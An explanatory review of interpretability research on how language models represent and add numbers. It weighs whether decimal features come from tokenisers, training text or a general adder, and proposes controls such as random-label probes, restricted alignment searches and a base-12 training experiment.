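In a full run, these networks train on 51 million sums, so even the rarest training problem comes up about fifty times. The researchers held back only 500 problems for testing, and the best of the networks still missed about one in seven of those problems.

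### How much practice each tokeniser requires

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters on 8,192 to 524,288 sums or products, using one, two or three digits per token (bases 10, 100 and 1,000). When the models started from random parameters, those using one digit per token consistently needed less data to reach the same performance, and increasing model size did not close the gap. For multiplication, the advantage of using one digit per token grew with more data.

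Zhou and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, so misaligned chunks can't explain why the longer tokens did worse. They attribute the result to token frequency, but they didn't equalise how often the tokens appear, so that explanation remains untested. Some of the training runs were also unstable, and the team did not search thoroughly for the best settings.

In models already pretrained on text, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that token size made little difference to addition after further training. The Pythia models had been pretrained mostly on numbers in longer tokens, which may have cancelled the advantage of single-digit tokens.

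The models also learned procedures that depended on the number of tokens. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, a base-1,000 model could add many eleven-digit numbers, because these still fit into four tokens. Accuracy dropped to zero when a number needed a fifth token. A base-10 model asked for 83186863480 + 3 answered 8318686351, as if the final 0 weren't there. It had added 3 to the tenth digit, the last position used in training.

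A more recent experiment mixed sums with ordinary text, which is closer to how language models learn. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, trained models with 53 million parameters on web text in which 7% of the tokens belonged to addition problems using numbers from 10 to 99. The models took a median of 205 million training tokens to reach 90% accuracy on new sums when each number was a single token, and 31 million, or 6.6 times fewer, when each digit was a separate token. Each figure comes from four seeds, and the researchers hadn't tuned the learning rate for these runs, so the ratio may differ at other rates.

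Hong and colleagues removed most of this gap without changing the tokens. They added a second loss that pulled the model's representations of numbers towards a helix, with the same decimal periods that earlier researchers had found in trained models. With this loss in an early part of training, whole-number models reached 90% after 37 to 41 million tokens. The loss helped digit models much less. When the numbers were assigned to the wrong points on the helix, the models learned more slowly than they did without the added loss.

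Whole-number tokens therefore seem to slow learning mainly because the model has to learn that 47 consists of four tens and seven units. With help on this, it can learn quickly even though it still has to produce the whole answer in one pass. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answer's tokenisation matters most. However, the models use the same embeddings for numbers in the input and the output, so the helix may also have made the answers easier to produce.

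### Spaces between the digits

Changing the format of a problem can make a large difference to accuracy even when every digit remains a separate token. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. The best network got 1% of new problems right when the digits followed each other directly, and 89% with a space between them.

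Unlike the commas that helped GPT-3.5, the spaces don't change how the digits are grouped. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces give the network somewhere to calculate. Without them, the state at each digit has to represent that digit and also predict the next. A space has no value to represent, so the network can use the state there to predict the next digit.

The network's state at the space before a digit represented the incoming carry as a position on a ring. To test whether the network used this carry, the researchers took two problems in which the products in one column had the same or nearly the same sum, but the carries into the column were 5 and 10. When they copied the state at the space from one problem into the other after the fifth of six layers, the network wrote the digit that the new carry required in 84% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the copied state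 could contain the column's total instead of the carry alone, but in either case the network was using an intermediate result.

The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because three networks with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78%, and the researchers trained only one without spaces. They also haven't tried putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer, so the benefit might come from having more positions to calculate in, whatever those positions contain. A network that wrote out its steps reached 100%.

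The effect is still large enough to matter for any comparison of tokenisers. Splitting 578 into three digits also gives a model more token positions and more forward passes, so an advantage for single-digit tokens may not come from the digits themselves.

### From sums to ordinary text

These experiments show that a tokeniser can cause decimal features and can strongly affect how easily a network learns to add. They don't show that the tokeniser caused the decimal features in Llama-3.1-8B. The networks were mostly small, and most were trained only on arithmetic, so no other kind of text could offset the tokeniser's effect. A language model is also trained on text where the same numbers appear in dates, prices and page references, and it has to predict the words around them too.

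Training on text changes the outcome even when the tokeniser stays the same. Fu and colleagues' single-token networks had no readable decimal remainders after training on sums, but their text-trained models, which used the same tokens for 0 to 999, did. The text-trained models had them even when no two number tokens could interact. Long sums and ordinary text are therefore each sufficient to produce decimal features, so finding these features in a model trained on both doesn't show which produced them.

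Text doesn't always teach a model enough about numbers to add them, either. Hong and colleagues removed some three-digit numbers from all the addition problems, so these numbers appeared only in the web text used for training. The models got at most about 11% of sums right for the removed numbers between 700 and 999. When the researchers placed the embeddings of these numbers on the helix and kept them there, accuracy rose to 99%. If they gave a number the position of a different one, the models nearly always added as if it were that other number. The models had learned a method of addition that worked for numbers they had never practised on, but they hadn't learned from the text where to place those numbers on the helix.

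## Controls that separate the explanations

No single experiment separates the three explanations for decimal features: the tokeniser, the text and a reused method of addition. The table lists the controls roughly in order of increasing effort. It makes sense to start at the top, because the first few can show that there is less to explain than it seemed.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
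|---|---|---|
| Number counts from the text, and an untrained network | That a pattern is evidence of arithmetic, if the counts or the untrained network have it too | All three explanations |
| Probes on shuffled labels | That the probe merely memorised its labels | All three, and whether the model uses what the probe reads |
| Interventions with predicted answers | That the feature plays no part in the answer | Why the feature has these periods |
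| Questions without digits | That the way the tokeniser splits the question causes the behaviour | What the tokeniser and the text did during training |
| A new tokeniser in training, all else fixed | The text as the sole cause, if the periods change | Two tokenisers that favour the same periods for different reasons, if they don't |
| Different tokens for question and answer | Either side as the sole cause of a difference | The influence of ordinary text |
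| A new numeral base in training | A preference for periods 2, 5 and 10 in any notation | Tokeniser or text, since both usually change |

### Counts and untrained networks

Number frequencies alone have the same Fourier spikes as trained models. When Fu and colleagues ran probes on the frequencies, the probes scored no better than chance. That comparison is a little unfair because a frequency is a single quantity, so a linear probe would probably miss last digits even if the frequencies reflected them. The transformer trained on randomly redrawn numbers is a better baseline because its embeddings are full-sized, and probes could not recover last digits from those either.

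The other baseline is a network with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and standard analyses found brain regions that predicted social emotions.

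The untrained baseline depends on the tokeniser, so each tokeniser needs its own. With single-digit tokens, all numbers ending in 7 have the same last token. The residual stream carries that token's embedding forward, so a probe should be able to read the last digit at that position even in an untrained network. When each number has its own token, the random embeddings have nothing in common, and a probe can only guess the last digit of numbers it hasn't seen. A score of 99% for last digits could therefore be trivial in Qwen but informative in Llama.

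### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect the probe's learning more than the model's. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then trained probes on both the random labels and the real ones. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

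They tried this with parts of speech in ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the large neural network could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

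The equivalent control for last digits would give every number a random label from 0 to 9. It adds little to tests on new numbers, such as Fu and colleagues', because a probe can't have memorised a label it never saw. It matters more for probes of the state after an equals sign, where a test sum such as 6 + 8 can have the same total as a training sum such as 5 + 9. All sums with the same total should get the same random label. If a probe can learn those labels, it could also have learned the real digits by memorising totals, and Baeumel and colleagues' probes may have done this.

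A probe can also pick up something simpler that correlates with its labels. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, so that the control probes could use position too. All 50 of the main probes still beat the controls. For sums, one could shuffle last digits only among totals of similar size.

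Random labels don't isolate the probe perfectly, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74% of random labels right. This made it look like the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Any labelling of words or numbers is easier to memorise if the representations make it easy to tell which word or number each one stands for. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the comparison with random labels by measuring how briefly one could describe the real labels to someone who already has the representations. This measure reflects the effort of extracting the information as well as the final accuracy.

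### What an alignment search can invent

Interventions test whether the model uses the information a probe decodes, and they are most useful when rival explanations predict different answers. For example, moving the model's internal state from "six months after August" into a plain sum should produce 14 if the model uses decimal addition (8 + 6) and 2 if it rotates around a 12-month cycle.

But some interventions also involve learning. Feucht and colleagues located the total in Llama-3.1-8B with distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such a search may use any reversible map, however complicated, it can match practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information in the input and could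 still lead to any output.

If the state still contains the whole question, a flexible enough map can identify the question, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce a state that leads to that answer. The computation is then attributed to the network even though the map did it.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, the swaps worked 100% of the time in language models with random parameters, which can't do the task.

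Restricting the search to linear maps helps separate the explanations. The linear map was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and its success roughly followed the model's progress on the task. Testing on new names also helps, because the flexible map failed on names that had not appeared in its training.

Linear maps can also mislead. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider them too permissive for comparing models with brains. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found an example in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that adds months in base ten. If the model computes 27 + 64 = 91 with a separate carry, then replacing that carry with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should produce 81. A search limited to rotations, like the one Feucht and colleagues used, could not find such a carry. A search that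 could also stretch and skew two of the dimensions found one that worked well at layer 20.

The carry that the search found appears to be spurious. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, another pushed the answer up or down by ten, and the search had combined the two. Moving a sum's state to where the other group's states normally lie left the answer unchanged, which should not happen if the model reads its carry there. Removing both directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average.

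As the researchers acknowledge, other parts of the model may compensate for the loss, which weakens that last test. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. After removing a period-10 circle, one should train a new probe on what remains, in case the model also stores the last digit elsewhere.

The results on months are open to the same doubt, to some extent. Rotations are safer than less constrained linear maps, but *Parasite Features* proves that they can also join unrelated directions under stricter conditions. Feucht and colleagues tested their search on new pairs of questions, but almost certainly not on new questions. They used only the month questions that the model answered correctly, of which there were about 188, so the 3,584 training pairs would use each one about 38 times on average. Leaving one month,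 or all totals above 20, out of training would make the test harder.

Transfer between tasks is a better safeguard, and the evidence holds up well under it. The search on month questions did not require separating totals that lead to the same month, and the search on plain sums never involved a month. Yet totals such as 3 and 15 stayed distinct when they were transferred to plain sums. The directions found for different tasks also overlapped much more around layer 18 than 1,000 random pairs of subspaces did. Switching off the 28 neurons makes the model get most sums wrong, so they matter, unlike the spurious carry. The steering experiment is the weakest evidence, because its enlarged circles moved the model's state far from where it normally lies.

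### Questions without digits

Writing "six months after August" in words removes the digits but not all traces of base ten, because English number words are also decimal. "Twenty-four", for example, is two tens and a four. Feucht and colleagues used month offsets up to twenty-four, so about half of their questions contained a word built on ten. Offsets up to twelve avoid this, as "eleven" and "twelve" don't visibly contain a ten. If the decimal periods were equally strong with these short offsets, the form of the number words could not be the reason.

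### Why released models are a poor control

Comparing released models costs far less than training new ones. But released models such as Llama and Mistral also differ in training text, size and vocabulary, and these differences can mimic or hide an effect of the tokeniser. Comparing versions within one family doesn't solve the problem, because a company that changes its tokeniser between versions usually changes the training text as well.

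Such comparisons are common, as Baeumel and colleagues' survey of 120 papers showed. They found the papers by searching four major conferences on language technology (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL) for titles that mentioned numbers, arithmetic or mathematics. The full breakdown is as follows:

| Treatment of number tokenisation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States how the models split numbers | 11 | 9% |
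| Compares models that split numbers differently, without saying so | 83 | 69% |
| Tests models of only one kind, without giving a reason | 20 | 17% |
| Unclear, because the tokenisers are not public | 6 | 5% |

Some of the papers in the 69% may still have reached correct conclusions, because the tokeniser may hardly have mattered. Baeumel and colleagues say they can't estimate how often it did matter. They also chose papers by title and classified them by hand, so other researchers might get somewhat different figures. They recommend that papers report number tokenisation alongside model size and training data and, where possible, compare models that tokenise numbers the same way. This would make the problem visible, but models with the same tokeniser can still differ in other ways.

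### Changing one thing in training

Changing the tokeniser always changes something else, even in a new training run. The same text contains more tokens when every digit is separate, so the single-digit model has more positions in which to compute. Extra positions can matter a great deal, and they seem to have mattered for the multiplication networks with spaces between digits. Adding two blank tokens after each three-digit chunk would even out the number of positions. Each digit token would still appear far more often than each chunk, so the comparison should also include a run in which the chunk model trains on more text.

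Separating the question's tokens from the answer's is harder still in ordinary text. Baeumel and colleagues could do it because their networks saw only sums and the loss covered only the part after the equals sign. In running text, the model predicts each number and then reads it as context for what follows, so every number is both output and input. An experiment on text would need a network that reads one kind of token and writes another.

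Changing the base normally changes the tokens along with the text, but an important part of the text can be kept fixed.

### An illustration with four models

A hypothetical experiment could use a large collection of web text and a copy in which every number is written in base 12, with A for ten and B for eleven. In the copy, 100 becomes 84 (eight twelves and four) and 2025 becomes 1209. Researchers would train two models on each version, one that splits numbers into single digits and one that splits them into three-digit chunks from the right, and repeat each run with several seeds. The chunk model would need 1,110 number tokens in base 10 (10 + 100 + 1,000) and 1,884 in base 12 (12 + 144 + 1,728).

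The conversion changes how numbers look but not which quantities people mention. A report that 100 people came to a lecture still refers to a hundred people, even though it now gives the number as 84. Round decimal quantities therefore remain common, and if one plots frequency against quantity, the peaks stay at periods 2, 5 and 10. The tokens, on the other hand, now follow base 12. The table shows which periods one would then expect when the models answer month questions:

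| Text | Tokens | Tokeniser sets the periods | Use of quantities in text sets them | Model reuses a general adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | Digits | 2, 5, 10 | 2, 5, 10 | Same as in its plain sums |
| Base 10 | Chunks | Any divisors of 1,000, such as 8 or 125 | 2, 5, 10 | Same as in its plain sums |
| Base 12 | Digits | 3, 4, 12 | 2, 5, 10 | Same as in its plain sums |
| Base 12 | Chunks | Any divisors of 1,728, such as 27 or 64 | 2, 5, 10 | Same as in its plain sums |

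The two middle explanations are about where the periods come from, and both assume that the model treats months as numbers. A model that instead rotated around the months would use period 12 in all four cases. The last explanation is about whether the model uses one method for everything, so it is compatible with either of the middle two.

The model with base-12 digits is the most informative control. Features with period 5 would suggest that the text is the cause, and features with period 3 would suggest the tokens, while period 2 would be consistent with either. Probing alone would not be enough, because a probe can read remainders modulo 3 in Llama-3-8B, which was never trained on base-12 text. Researchers would have to change the period-3 and period-5 features and see which change alters the answer.

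In both chunk models, each whole number below 1,000 is a single token, so changing the base only renames those tokens. If the two models end up with different periods, the cause must mainly be longer numbers, which the tokeniser splits at different points in each base.

Months are an awkward test for base 12 because the last base-12 digit of the total already gives the month. Fourteen is written as 12 in base 12, and its last digit, 2, means February. A period-12 feature could therefore belong to either an adder for numbers or a representation of the cycle of months. Testing weekdays would help separate these explanations, since a period-12 feature has no natural role in a seven-day week. Testing the same total in a plain sum, without months, would also help.

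The results might well be mixed:

- If the model with base-12 digits used periods 3 and 5 together, both the tokens and the text would have contributed. Ablating each set of features in turn would show which matters more.
- If that model used periods 3, 4 and 12 but the base-12 chunk model used 2, 5 and 10, the tokeniser would set the periods where it exposes single digits, and the text would set them otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B's decimal periods would then probably come from text.
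- If the embeddings had decimal periods but the neurons that add had periods 3 and 4, the text would have shaped the representation and the tokens the computation.
- If a model used different periods for months and for plain sums, it would not have a general adder, wherever the periods came from.

Decimal periods in all four models would be strong evidence against the tokeniser as the cause, but only if the conversion had been thorough. It would have to change words like "twenty-four" and the endings in 21st, 22nd and 23rd, which depend on the last decimal digit. Even then, metric units and percentages would favour powers of ten.

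The main practical obstacle is model size. GPT-2 got most month questions wrong, and models as small as those Fu and colleagues trained might do no better. The four models would have to be considerably larger, or all receive the same short training on month questions, which could teach them a method they would not otherwise have learned.

### A cheaper version for a finished model

One could build on the adder that Llama-3.1-8B already has by training two copies of the model a little further on the same sums, one in base 10 and the other in base 12, with digit tokens and a marker for the base. This training should include no month questions. One could then ask both copies, in words, for the month six months after August and look for the periods at layer 18.

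If the base-12 copy now used periods 3 and 4 for months, training on written sums would have changed an adder the model also uses for months, and notation alone would be enough to set that adder's periods. If the copy still used 2, 5 and 10 for months, it might have built a second adder for base 12 and left the old one unchanged. Switching off the 28 neurons would help test this, because the copy should still get base-12 sums right if it has a separate adder for them.

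Another test takes even less compute because it needs no training. Llama's vocabulary includes the ten single digits, so researchers can feed it 36 + 48 as 3|6 + 4|8 and check whether the same 28 neurons compute the total. If they do, the adder doesn't need each number to arrive as a single token. Neither experiment can show how the adder first formed, because the model has already been trained on decimal text split into three-digit chunks.
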